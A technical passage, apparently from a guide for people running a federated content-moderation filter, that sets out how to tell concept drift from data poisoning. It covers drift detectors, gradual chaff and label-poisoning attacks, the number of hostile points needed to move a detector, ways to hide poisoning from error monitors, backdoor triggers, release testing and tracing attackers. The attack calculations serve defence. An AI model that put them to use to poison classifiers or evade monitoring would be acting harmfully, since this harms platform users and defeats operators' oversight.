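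The number of labelled posts ADWIN needs therefore depends heavily on which results the coordinator feeds it. The coin-scam attack raised the overall error rate by only 0.75 points. To detect that change, by this formula, ADWIN would need about 376,000 labelled posts from before it and as many from after. If ADWIN receives only the results for harmful posts, where errors rise from 10% to 20%, it needs about 1,570 harmful posts on each side, which means labelling roughly 21,000 random posts per side. Versions of the test that account for the low variance of rare errors need fewer, but volunteers will still struggle to label enough.

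Researchers disagree about whether ADWIN catches gradual drift. *FLAME* describes it as effective, because the window can grow long enough to reveal slow changes. Dasari calls it "blind to gradual drift", probably because Dasari's experiments limited the window to 500 results. Under the formula above, the error rate must rise by about 24 points between the two halves of such a window for ADWIN to signal drift. In the simulated gradual drift, the error rate of a model that nobody retrained rose from about 24% to about 50% over 1,000 examples, so the two halves of the window would have differed by only 6 or 7 points. ADWIN could have signaled the same overall rise if it had been sudden.

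Rare classes caused the opposite problem, false alarms. In 51 of 54 trial configurations on the card transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent, ADWIN used all its allowed retrainings before any drift occurred.

All error-based tests also depend on how quickly labels arrive. If moderators take two weeks to review posts, even a perfect detector only measures how the filter performed two weeks ago. At 75 additional misses a day, 1,050 more harmful posts would get through in that time. Dasari's simulations avoid the problem by supplying the correct label right after each prediction.

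### Drift that arrives at different times

A new insult rarely reaches every server on the same day, and no single weight suits all servers while it spreads. Suppose a nickname turns hateful on two of ten servers, while users of the other eight still use it innocently. Training gives it a weight of 1.2 on the first two servers and 0 on the rest, so the equally weighted average is 0.24 and posts with no other suspicious phrase pass everywhere. The average rises by 0.12 with each server the insult reaches, and first exceeds the threshold of 1.0 at nine servers. Until then, the filter misses the insult on up to eight servers, and once the average passes the threshold, it flags innocent posts on the tenth.

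A detector that pools errors from all servers will also react late. If errors rise by 5 points on two of ten equally large servers, the pooled rate rises by only 1 point.

Jothimurugesan and colleagues found such a case when classifying buildings and land use in satellite images. In Africa, single-unit homes became more common and places of worship rarer, while the worldwide mix changed slowly. After the largest change, in 2014, a model trained on all regions correctly classified 48% of the African images and 66% of the others.

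Their method, FedDrift, keeps several shared models and lets contributors move between them. At each time step, every contributor tests the existing models on its newest data and chooses the one with the lowest loss, a measure of error. Let $\ell_{c,m}^{(t)}$ be the loss of model $m$ on contributor $c$'s data at time $t$. If even the best model has become clearly worse,

$$\min_m \ell_{c,m}^{(t)} > \min_m \ell_{c,m}^{(t-1)} + \delta$$

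the contributor starts a new model of its own. (Here $\delta$ is a tolerated increase in loss.) A server that the insult reaches late doesn't have to start one, because a model that fits its new data already exists.

Several contributors may start separate models for the same change, so the coordinator looks for models to merge. It tests model $i$ on data belonging to model $j$, which gives a loss $L_{ij}$, and calculates

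$$D(i,j) = \max(L_{ij} - L_{ii},\; L_{ji} - L_{jj},\; 0)$$

If two servers' new models have losses of 0.06 and 0.05 on their own data and 0.10 and 0.11 on each other's, the distance is 0.06. This is below the threshold $\delta = 0.1$, so the coordinator averages the two models into one. It repeats this check at every time step, since new models may need more training before they resemble each other. Each group then trains its model by federated averaging.

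The table shows accuracy in some of the tests. In the digit test, ten contributors' labels for certain pairs of digits were swapped at different times. "Best existing method" is the highest score among seven earlier approaches. The ideal method was given information about which contributors had changed and when.

| Test | Plain federated averaging | Best existing method | FedDrift | Ideal method |
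|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points inside or outside a circle that moves | 88.4% | 96.0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Digits with several label changes | 83.0% | 83.0% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Satellite images | 58.6% | 58.9% | 64.8% | Unknown |

FedDrift did slightly worse than an existing method on two simpler tests. The averages for the simulated data leave out the time steps at which drift occurred, when no method could yet have adapted. The researchers chose the best $\delta$ for each dataset, although using a fixed value of 0.04 changed the results by at most about one point.

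Later studies were less favourable to FedDrift. *Classifier Clustering and Feature Alignment for Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (2024) found that it could not accurately merge models when contributors held different kinds of data. In *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts*, Li, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026) found that FedDrift scored below plain averaging on four standard image datasets, for example 57.0% against 71.8% on digits. It beat plain averaging on two real-world datasets, for example 72.3% against 59.1% on chest X-rays. The researchers couldn't run FedDrift with 50 or more contributors because it needed too much computing power.

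In their alternative, FEROMA, each contributor sends a short statistical profile of its data, with random noise added for privacy. The coordinator compares this profile with those from the previous round and gives the contributor an average of the earlier models, weighted towards those with similar profiles. FEROMA scored 90.7% on digits, but its 72.4% on the chest X-rays was practically the same as FedDrift's score. A new contributor without labels gets a model trained on posts that resemble its own. This comparison can't show whether the contributor would label the same posts differently, although Li and colleagues show that a small labelled sample helps.

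*FedDAA* also groups contributors, but by how they label similar content, and tries to preserve useful knowledge from earlier data. None of these tests included hostile contributors. Jothimurugesan and colleagues assume that every observed drift deserves a response, and leave preventing anomalies from corrupting merged models to future work.

### When the component beneath the filter changes

Perspective, the toxicity classifier that supplied FedMod's labels, changed while researchers were relying on it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored a public collection of about 100,000 web texts in February 2023. The collection's creators had scored the same texts with Perspective by September 2020. The number of text openings with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 openings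 dropped below 0.5, and only 232 rose above it.

The texts were identical, so only the classifier could have changed. A server that kept its threshold at 0.5 would have become much more tolerant without anyone intending it. The change also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored its models' outputs at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them all in April 2023, one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place out of 37 on the share of toxic outputs, although HELM was only about six months old. Perspective's operators had warned that they could not notify users of every update.

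Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A moderation coordinator can similarly rescore a few hundred fixed posts every day. If the scores change, the software has changed, since the posts are the same. If the scores stay constant while errors on new posts rise, either the kind of posts people write or what people consider harmful has changed.

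Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, will close the service after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw accepted new access requests only until February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration. A coordinator that uses Perspective should score its fixed posts with both Perspective and the intended replacement before the service closes, because a threshold of 0.5 may not mean the same thing on the new service.

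Many filters use a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A small classifier trained on these embeddings then decides whether the post is harmful. If the supplier updates the language model, the embeddings change but the classifier doesn't. In the workshop paper *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 10,000 news comments, half of them toxic. They trained a simple classifier on embeddings from small language models, then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments.

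The classifier's ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8, so a coordinator who watched only confidence might not have noticed the drop in ROC-AUC.

The experiment produced these shifts by adding noise, not by updating a language model. Sahoo and colleagues list the size of shifts in real updates as unknown. The noise was also much larger than they suggest. At the critical level, 0.02, their formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions. Its total length is about $0.02 \times \sqrt{896} = 0.6$, compared with 1 for the embedding itself. Noise of that length turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, while they describe the turn as about 1 degree.

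Sahoo and colleagues report a similar collapse after shifting all embeddings in the same direction, which is hard to explain. In a linear classifier, such a shift adds the same amount to every comment's score, so it should hardly affect the ranking that ROC-AUC measures. The study gives a good reason not to rely on confidence, and to retest a classifier on labelled examples whenever the model beneath it changes, though it does not show that ordinary updates break safety classifiers. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining after every update, but testing the classifier with the actual new version would show whether that is necessary.

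### Fixed, triggered and continuous retraining

A coordinator can retrain on a fixed schedule, wait for a trigger such as an ADWIN alarm, or update the filter continuously as labels arrive. Dasari compared these options in 3,933 simulated runs, each allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The table shows the average accuracy, on artificial data after the drift began, of a model that did not change between retrainings.

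| Schedule | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors exceed a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN signals a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining at fixed intervals worked best except when the data switched back and forth, where the difference could be due to chance. The error threshold used most of its allowed retrainings before the drift, and ADWIN often left some of its own unused. The threshold did poorly partly because it was set too close to the normal error rate. It triggered when errors in the last 200 predictions exceeded 27%, while the normal rate was about 24%. With 200 predictions, chance alone moves the rate by about 3 points, so false triggers were inevitable.

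When the model also learned from each example as it arrived, the retraining schedule made almost no difference. All four options, including never retraining in full, averaged 77.1% to 77.4% on the artificial data. On records of network intrusions, a model that was never retrained in full reached 96.0% with continuous updates and 28.7% without them. These results come from a single-author preprint that tested a simple linear model with immediate labels, so they may not hold for a filter built on a language model whose labels arrive weeks later. Continuous updating also lets poisoned labels affect the model immediately, before anyone has tested the new version.

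A slow pipeline can cause a system to skip scheduled retrainings. In one of Dasari's settings, the schedule called for retraining every 500 examples, but training and installing each new version took 520. Since a new run couldn't start until the last one had finished, the system skipped every second scheduled retraining. A coordinator that needs ten days to collect labels, train and test shouldn't plan weekly releases.

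None of these schedules weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of errors. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, do so by minimising

$$\alpha r + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t$$

where $r$ is the number of retrainings over $T$ periods, $e_t$ is the error rate in period $t$, and $\alpha$ is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every decision in a period wrong.

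Suppose the ten servers classify 300,000 posts a month and one retraining counts as much as 3,000 wrong decisions, so $\alpha = 0.01$. If the error rate rises by 0.25 points for each month since the last retraining, monthly retraining counts as 3,000 errors a month. Retraining every three months counts as 1,000 errors a month plus an average of 750 additional errors, or 1,750. Retraining once a year comes to 4,375. The quarterly schedule has the lowest total of the three, even though a sensitive detector might raise an alarm every month. Regol and colleagues report that drift detectors trigger retraining far too often when it is expensive. Their method forecasts the error rates of current and future versions from past ones, and had a lower combined total for retraining and errors than existing methods on seven datasets.

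### Short and long memory

Each retraining also requires a decision about how much old data to use. Training only on recent data lets a classifier adapt quickly, but it provides fewer examples and leaves out old problems that may return. If a tax-refund scam appears every January, a filter trained only on the latest month will have no examples of the scam when it returns the following year. Including older data keeps those examples but slows adaptation to other changes. If the training set holds 1,000 old posts in which a nickname was harmless and 100 recent ones in which it is an insult, the classifier will still tend to treat the nickname as harmless.

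The FedDrift experiments show that training on old data can hurt or help accuracy. In a test where every label eventually reversed, a single model trained on all past data averaged 52.1% accuracy, while one trained only on the latest time step reached 86.3%. In the digit test, where most labels stayed the same, the model trained on all past data did slightly better, with 83.0% against 81.4%.

*Experiments with Two Approaches for Tracking Drifting Concepts* (Koychev, 2007) studies two ways to decide how much a model should rely on older examples. One gives examples less weight as they age. If the weight halves every month, a six-month-old post counts 1/64 as much as a new one. The other uses a statistical test to detect a change, then picks the window of past examples that should work best on new ones. In *Efficient data stream classification via probabilistic adaptive windows* (2013), Bifet,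 Pfahringer and colleagues keep some older examples alongside the most recent ones, so a model can adapt quickly without losing everything it learned earlier.

A coordinator can also train two filters, one on recent posts and one on all past posts, and compare their errors on new labels. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes a method based on this idea, called Paired Learners. When the filter trained on recent posts is repeatedly right where the other is wrong, old examples have become misleading. For the ten servers, that would be a reason to relabel old posts containing the nickname but keep the old tax-refund scams whose labels are still correct.

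## Telling slow poisoning from drift

Retraining lets a filter follow gradual changes in what people write, but it also lets an attacker mislead the filter gradually. Suppose false labels from the tenth server lower the shared weight of "double your coins" from 1.1 by 0.02 a week. After six weeks the weight is 0.98 and the coin scam passes. A coordinator who investigates only weekly changes above 0.05 will miss this decline. Honest labels could also cause the same decline, for example if a popular game lets players double their coins and moderators start to label posts about it as harmless.

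The coordinator can catch the decline by also comparing each new version of the filter with a frozen copy from before the decline began. With the same limit of 0.05, that comparison raises an alarm in the third week. It shows how much the filter has changed, but not whether the change was right.

### Raising the poison week by week

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies poisoning of a detector that looks for unusual traffic on large computer networks. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which traffic varies most. The detector treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic doesn't fit them. An attacker who plans to flood a target can prepare by sending extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route while the detector is learning. The attacker varies the volume of chaff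 strongly, so PCA treats large swings on that route as normal and the later flood doesn't stand out.

The attack needs little extra traffic. In *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, Rubinstein reports that adding enough chaff to raise traffic volume by 10% made the detector miss seven times as many attacks.

That attack put all the chaff into one training period. In a slower version, which the researchers call Boiling Frog, the detector retrains every week on only the traffic that its current version doesn't flag. The attacker therefore starts with a little chaff and adds more each week, so each new version tolerates slightly more than the last. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared chaff that grew by 1%, 2%, 5% and 15% a week. The two faster schedules significantly raised the miss rate within a few weeks, while the slower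 ones took many weeks but were stealthier. In the group's tests, growth of 5% a week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading the detector after three weeks.

The researchers' alternative detector, also called Antidote, chooses the main directions with a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect, and sets its alarm threshold by a different formula. Nelson tested both detectors on Abilene, an American research network with 144 traffic flows. They performed similarly on clean data, but 10% chaff made the original much less accurate and Antidote only slightly less. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Integrity Attack Case Study*, add that Antidote raised far fewer false alarms when poisoned. It would probably be slow to adapt to real drift, since a method that ignores a minority of unusual values will also ignore a legitimate change that has only just begun.

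Some detectors that keep learning are harder to poison, as *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found for neural networks that monitor industrial control systems.

### How far hostile points can push a moving average

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how many hostile examples an attacker needs against a very simple detector. The detector represents each item as a point, takes the average of past points as its centre, and accepts any item within a distance $r$ of that centre. An attacker who wants a more distant item accepted has to move the centre towards it. The best strategy is to send points exactly $r$ from the current centre, in the direction of that item, because these are the furthest points that the detector still accepts and learns from.

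Each such point moves the centre by $r$ divided by the number of points in the average. If the detector starts with $n$ points and remembers everything, that number keeps growing and each new point counts for less. After $i$ hostile points, the centre has moved by $D$ times $r$, where

$$D \approx \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \approx \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

With 1,000 starting points, moving the centre by $3r$ therefore takes $1{,}000\,(e^3 - 1)$, or about 19,100, hostile points. If the detector's memory is fixed at 1,000 points, each hostile point moves the centre by $r/1{,}000$, so $D = i/n$ and 3,000 hostile points are enough.

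The figure of 3,000 applies to a detector that makes room for each new point by removing an imaginary point located at the current average. A more common design drops the oldest point instead. Early in the attack, the oldest points are honest and lie near the original centre, so replacing one with a hostile point moves the average by more than $r/1{,}000$. Applying the same reasoning to this design gives the last column of the table.

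| Distance the centre must move | Remembers everything | Fixed memory, removes the average | Fixed memory, removes the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.18r$ | 200 | 180 | 170 |
| $r$ | 1,700 | 1,000 | 690 |
| $3r$ | 19,100 | 3,000 | 1,700 |

A long memory gives strong protection only if the attacker's target is far from the centre. In Kloft and Laskov's tests on real web traffic, the centre had to move by only about $0.06r$ to $0.18r$ before the detector accepted one of 20 kinds of attack. At those distances, keeping all past data hardly helps, and it makes the detector slow to adapt to legitimate changes in the traffic.

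### When honest examples pull the centre back

All these figures assume that every new point is hostile. If only a share $\nu$ is hostile and the honest points still average out at the original centre, each hostile point pushes the centre forward by $r/n$ and each honest one pulls it back by $Dr/n$ on average. The two effects cancel out when

$$\nu = (1-\nu)\,D, \qquad \text{or} \qquad D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

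An attacker who supplies 10% of the points can therefore move the centre by $0.11r$ on average, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by $3r$ takes more than 75% of the points.

This limit depends on the detector learning from every honest point, even those it would flag. Kloft and Laskov call that assumption artificial. If the detector learns only from points it accepts, it starts to reject honest points as the centre moves away from them, which weakens their pull. If honest points are spread evenly along a line, up to $r$ on either side of the original centre, their pull is strongest when the centre has moved by $r$. An attacker who supplies more than 20% of the points can overcome that pull and move the centre as far as they like. If the detector learned from all honest points, an attacker supplying 20% would move the centre by only $0.25r$.

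Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false alarm rate. If the detector flags more than a share $\alpha$ of honest points, the operator restores a safe version and pauses learning. With this brake, the average displacement is at most

$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

For a hostile share of 10% and an $\alpha$ of 0.5%, this is $0.117r$, barely more than before. To estimate the false alarm rate reliably, they suggest holding back new data for a period, such as 24 hours, before training the detector on it.

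The formulas matched the simulations well. For one attack on a web server, they predicted that the attacker would need 15.2% of the traffic, and the simulated attack succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%. Across the 20 kinds of attack, the required share ranged from about 5% to 15%. That much traffic is hard to supply on a busy website but within reach of one server among ten.

However, both limits assume that honest data don't drift. If honest posts change, the detector flags more of them, and the brake stops it from learning just when it needs to adapt. When false alarms rise, the operator has good reason to pause and investigate, but can't tell from the rise alone whether an attacker caused it.

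### Sudden poisoning that passes for drift

The speed of a change is not enough to tell drift from an attack. The Boiling Frog attack shows that gradual changes can be hostile. *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, from the Finnish security company F-Secure, shows that an abrupt attack can look like ordinary drift. The company attacked a detector trained on reports from 247 computers ("clients").

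The detector looks for programs that start other programs in unusual combinations. For example, Microsoft Word often starts other programs and many programs start the Windows command prompt, but Word rarely starts the command prompt, so that combination suggests a malicious document. Every day, each client reports how often it saw each combination, and a central server adds up the counts. Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, give the score, which apart from some small constants is

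$$\text{score}(A, B) = \frac{N_{AB} \times N}{N_A \times N_B}$$

where $N_{AB}$ is the number of times program $A$ started program $B$, $N_A$ the number of times $A$ started anything, $N_B$ the number of times anything started $B$, and $N$ the total number of launches. A low score is suspicious.

Suppose that in 10 million launches, Word started other programs 20,000 times, and the command prompt was started 50,000 times, only once by Word. The score is 0.01. If one hostile client then reports 500 invented launches of the command prompt by Word, the score rises to 4.8. The average client in F-Secure's data reported about 91,000 launches a day, so 500 more would hardly stand out.

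In the real data, 410 fake launches made a background program starting the Chrome browser look much less suspicious, and 3,244 put the combination in the most ordinary category. The attacker had to guess what other clients would report that day, so injecting exactly the calculated number of launches worked about half the time, while injecting 20% more always worked.

F-Secure also tested an attack in which the attacker never reports the combination they want to use. The detector ranks combinations by rarity, so the attacker reports many other rare ones until the target is no longer among the rarest. With 9,047 invented launches, the target moved from suspicion level 50 to level 30. F-Secure notes that ordinary drift could easily have caused the change in scores. A larger attack, with 345,466 invented launches, changed the scores so much that monitoring the thresholds between levels would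 have caught it.

Comparing a client's report with its earlier ones often exposed the larger injections, but injections of a few hundred launches were still hard to detect. Some honest clients also report so many launches that an attacker's inflated counts stand out less. One of the 247 clients reported 5.6 million launches, a quarter of the total.

### Filtering suspicious contributions

*A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) describes F-Secure's attempt to stop these attacks, using reports from 3,149 clients. The median and a heavily trimmed mean stopped a single attacker who inflated one combination's count. They failed for four of five target combinations when five clients attacked together, and for all five when ten did. Ten clients are 0.3% of the total, but at most five honest clients had reported each target combination,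 and the median and trimmed mean used only the counts from clients that had reported it. For rare content, a coordinator therefore has to count attackers as a share of the contributors who have that content.

Marchal and colleagues also warn that scaling every report to the same total can make poisoning easier, because it shrinks large honest reports and so gives poisoned ones more relative weight. A cap on each server's posts could have the same effect if one large honest server holds most of the examples of a scam.

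F-Secure's own filter checks each client's report before the server adds it to the total. It divides combinations into levels of suspicion and calculates two numbers for each of the nine levels above the most ordinary one. The first is the share of the client's launches at that level, which rises when an attacker reports many rare combinations. The second is the largest share held by any single combination at that level, which rises when an attacker inflates one count. The filter learns the normal range of these 18 numbers from honest reports and rejects reports outside it.

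In one test, the filter caught all 1,000 poisoned reports for every target. When 5 to 50 clients split an attack among themselves, it missed only one report, in one of the 50-client attacks. It also changed the detector less, moving each combination by an average of 0.14 levels, compared with at least 0.75 for the robust rules.

These results are encouraging, but F-Secure had designed the attacks before it built the filter, so they don't show how well it would work against an attacker who knows the 18 numbers. False alarms are also a bigger problem when attacks are rare. When attackers inflated one count, about 85% of the reports the filter rejected were poisoned, so catching 1,000 poisoned reports meant rejecting roughly 176 honest ones. If there had been only one attacker and the same number of false alarms, the attacker would have been one of about 177 rejected clients.

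F-Secure then ran a version of the filter set to treat far fewer reports as abnormal for three months, on more than 40,000 reports a day. It rejected about 40 a day, even though no poisoning was taking place. The researchers examined 20 repeatedly rejected clients. Sixteen were behaving legitimately, including servers under maintenance, computers with rare software and three clients that had just joined. One was malfunctioning, and three were running malicious programs for security tests or research. Patel describes the filter as apparently immune to drift, because its rejection rate stayed low without retraining. The low rate shows that the filter tolerated three months of honest changes, but the trial included no attacks, so it didn't test whether the filter would still have caught them.

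A moderation coordinator could calculate similar numbers for each server, such as the share of its harmless labels that went to posts the current filter flags, and the largest share that any single phrase accounts for. Both would rise if the tenth server suddenly labelled coin scams as harmless, but they would also rise if a gaming server joined.

### Attacks on the drift detector itself

A separate drift detector gives an attacker a second target. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) examine this risk in malware detection, where drift detectors often use machine learning too. They note that drift detectors and malware classifiers have different purposes and work differently, so it was unclear how known attacks on the classifiers would affect a system that uses both.

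An attacker may want to avoid triggering the drift detector. Detectors such as ADWIN track the filter's errors, so an attacker can hide the damage if contributors supply the labels used to count those errors. Once false labels have trained the filter to pass the coin scam, more false labels will make those passes count as correct. The measured error rate then stays flat while the real miss rate doubles. The coordinator can prevent this by calculating errors only from labels that contributors cannot influence.

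An attacker could also trigger an alarm on purpose. Suppose the coordinator responds to every alarm by deleting old training data, which cuts a memory of 10,000 points to 1,000. In Kloft and Laskov's fixed-memory model, moving the centre by $r$ then takes 1,000 hostile points instead of 10,000. The coordinator should therefore review each alarm before deleting any old data.

### Deciding what to do with a suspicious change

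A coordinator doesn't have to establish anyone's motives before deciding what to train on, because a label's effect on the filter depends on whether it is correct, not on why someone sent it. Motives matter more for deciding whether to trust an account's other contributions. The first step is to keep the disputed labels out of training without deleting them. The next is to ask four questions.

| Question | If yes | If no | When the answer is inconclusive |
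|---|---|---|---|
| Do the new labels come mainly from a few accounts or new ones? | Keep holding them, and count each account once | Continue with the other checks | A new community has joined, or an attacker has let fake accounts age |
| Does the change appear in posts the coordinator collected at random? | Label those posts afresh and add them to training | Keep the new labels out of the shared filter, but let a server use them locally | The change affects only one language, or the attacker also writes posts |
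| Do trusted labellers choose the same labels without seeing them? | Train on the labels, whoever sent them | Relabel the posts, and check the senders' earlier labels | Labellers don't know the slang or disagree about the policy |
| Does anyone profit from the change? | Check a larger sample | Check the usual sample | Honest users profit too, or the motive is hidden |

Suppose users send 600 labels over six weeks marking posts containing "double your coins" as harmless. Thirty accounts opened in the past two months sent 480 of them, and 120 older accounts sent one each. Counting each account once reduces the new accounts' share from 80% to 20%, but doesn't show whether the labels are correct.

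The coordinator next searches a random sample of posts from all ten servers and finds 40 that contain the phrase. Trusted labellers judge 26 to be scams and 14 to be about a new game. The game is real, so part of the change is drift. The labellers then judge a random sample of 30 posts with disputed labels from each group of accounts. All 30 posts that the new accounts called harmless are scams, while 27 of the 30 labelled by older accounts are about the game. If 10% of the new accounts' disputed labels were correct, a sample of 30 would include at least one correct label about 96% of the time.

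Both drift and poisoning are therefore under way, and the attacker may have chosen this phrase because the game makes the poisoning look like drift. The coordinator should relabel the new accounts' posts as scams and train on the older accounts' labels after correcting the few errors in them. It should also check what the new accounts sent earlier to find out how many past versions of the filter may need repair. To allow posts about the game and still catch the scam, the filter needs to learn from other words in the posts, such as the game's name or a promise of guaranteed returns. Lowering the weight of the shared phrase would not be enough to separate the two.

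These checks are sometimes inconclusive. The labels may come from established accounts, the posts may be too few to sample, and the trusted labellers may disagree. The coordinator then has to compare the harm from the two possible mistakes. Suppose that keeping the old filter would wrongly remove 40 game posts a day if the change is honest, and that accepting the new labels would let through 75 scam posts a day if it is not. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the coordinator should accept the labels only if the probability $p$ that the change is honest satisfies $40p > 75(1-p)$, or $p$ above about 65%. If a scam post does ten times as much harm as a wrongful removal, $p$ must be above about 95%. With so few posts, the coordinator could instead send every post containing the phrase to a moderator until the evidence is clearer, and use the moderators' decisions as additional labels for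 the next check.

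## Testing an update before release and repairing a poisoned classifier

A wrong decision about disputed labels harms users only once the coordinator releases a filter trained on them. Bursztein recommends two checks before release. The new version must accurately classify a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content, and the coordinator should compare its decisions with the previous version's on the same traffic.

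### From training to release

The coordinator trains a candidate and freezes it, so that nothing changes between the tests and the release. It then scores the candidate on the reference set, a collection of trusted, labelled posts kept out of training. A coordinator that uses FLTrust needs a separate collection for this test, because FLTrust steers every update towards its own trusted posts, and the candidate's score on those posts would be too high.

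Next, both versions classify the same live posts, but only the old version's decisions take effect. Bursztein calls this a dark launch. To find out which version is better, the coordinator only has to label the posts on which they disagree, because on the rest they are either both right or both wrong.

Suppose false labels have again lowered the weight of "double your coins" to 0.95 in the candidate, while honest labels have improved other weights. The two versions disagree on 135 of a day's 10,000 posts. The candidate passes 75 coin scams that the old version flags, but it also passes 40 harmless posts that the old version wrongly flags and catches 20 harmful ones that the old version misses. It makes 15 more errors overall, so accuracy falls only from 97.4% to 97.25%. But a coordinator who labels the disagreements and sorts them by phrase will see that the candidate is wrong about all 75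 that contain "double your coins". Sorting by language, server and account age can reveal other patterns. Labelling 135 posts is far less work than measuring the miss rate on a random sample.

Live traffic in June contains no January tax-refund scams, so the coordinator should also run both versions on stored posts from January. Bursztein suggests this kind of backtesting as an alternative to the dark launch, but the two tests cover different posts.

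The candidate then takes over a small share of decisions, say 5%. This step can reveal problems that a dark launch cannot, because users only appeal decisions that take effect. If the earlier checks had missed the coin scam, about four more scam posts a day would get through at this stage, instead of the 75 in a full release. The coordinator keeps the old version ready, with its threshold and software, and decides beforehand which results will trigger a switch back to it.

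### What the tests can miss

Suppose five of the 5,000 posts in the reference set are in Welsh. If the old version classified all five correctly and the candidate gets all five wrong, the overall error rate rises by just 0.1 percentage points.

A perfect score on five posts means little too. If a filter misclassifies a share $p$ of a group's posts, it gets $n$ random ones right with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is therefore

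$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 45% for five posts and about 1% for 300. The coordinator would have to sample about 300,000 posts at random to find 300 in Welsh, so they need to search for Welsh posts deliberately.

A larger test sample doesn't expose a backdoor if none of its posts contain the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a digit classifier by plain averaging, with 20 of 100 contributors hostile. The trigger worked 99% of the time, but the backdoored model misclassified only 2% of ordinary digits, compared with 4% for a model trained without an attack. A coordinator who compared the two models only on ordinary digits would have released the backdoored one.

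Guessing the trigger is hopeless if it can be any sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are $10^{16}$ such sequences, and testing them all at a million a second would take over 300 years. A dark launch doesn't help if the attacker waits for the full release before using the trigger. If the old version already contains the backdoor, the two versions will agree even on posts with the trigger.

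Reference sets also become outdated. If a set was labelled before a nickname became an insult, a candidate that has learned the new meaning will score worse on it. The coordinator should date every example, add recent ones regularly and review old labels. Keeping part of the set unchanged lets the coordinator compare versions over time.

If scammers obtain the test set, they can pick a phrase it doesn't cover. The test posts can also end up in contributors' training data, and then a good score may only mean that the filter has memorized them. This is especially likely with public posts, so the coordinator should search the pooled training data for copies. In federated learning, the coordinator can't see the training data and has to rely on new posts that contributors haven't had time to label.

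### Containing the damage and restoring a version

When a poisoned version is released, the coordinator must first stop it from doing more harm. Bursztein advises having controls ready to delay or halt processing, and knowing whom to call. For the coin scam, the coordinator could stop accepting updates and send every post containing "double your coins" to a moderator. It should also recheck posts the filter has already passed, because at 75 missed scam posts a day, ten days of poisoned filtering leave 750 online.

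Restoring an earlier version is quick, but the coordinator may not know which version is clean. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that the server does not know in which round an attack began. In the six-week attack described earlier, the version from the fifth week gives the phrase a weight of 1.00. That is just enough to catch the scam, but the version still contains five weeks of poisoning. Once the coordinator has found one post that the attack lets through, it can run that post through every stored version and look for the week when the post's score began to fall. Restoring a version that old also discards what the filter has since learned from honest labels.

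### Tracing the contributions responsible

A misclassified post can also help to identify the attacker. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, describe FLForensics, which stores the shared model and every contributor's update at regular intervals. Given a misclassified input $x$ and the wrong label $y$, it calculates for each contributor $i$

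$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot u_i^{(t)}$$

where the sum covers the stored rounds, $w_t$ is the shared model, $u_i^{(t)}$ the contributor's update and $\alpha_t$ the step size. The loss $\ell$ is small when the model confidently gives the wrong label. A high score therefore means that the contributor's updates pushed the model towards this particular mistake.

Some honest contributors also score highly. For example, a server with almost no harmful posts pushes the filter towards labelling everything harmless. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, $s_i'$, for a random input with the same label. Suppose a group of hostile servers averages 0.9 on the first score and 0.1 on the second, while an equally large group of honest servers averages 0.8 and 0.9. The ratio of second to first score is 0.11 for the hostile group, 1.13 for the honest group and 0.59 for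 both together. FLForensics flags groups whose ratio is no higher than the combined one, so it flags only the hostile group.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets and one dataset of tweets, with 20% of contributors hostile. The method classified at least 95% of contributors correctly in all 15 combinations of dataset and attack. On the tweets, it flagged every hostile contributor and wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest ones. With only the first score, it wrongly flagged at least 10% of honest contributors in 13 of the 15 combinations. FLDetector, which looks for inconsistent updates during training, did far worse. On three of the image datasets, it flagged every honest contributor and no hostile one under the small-shift attack.

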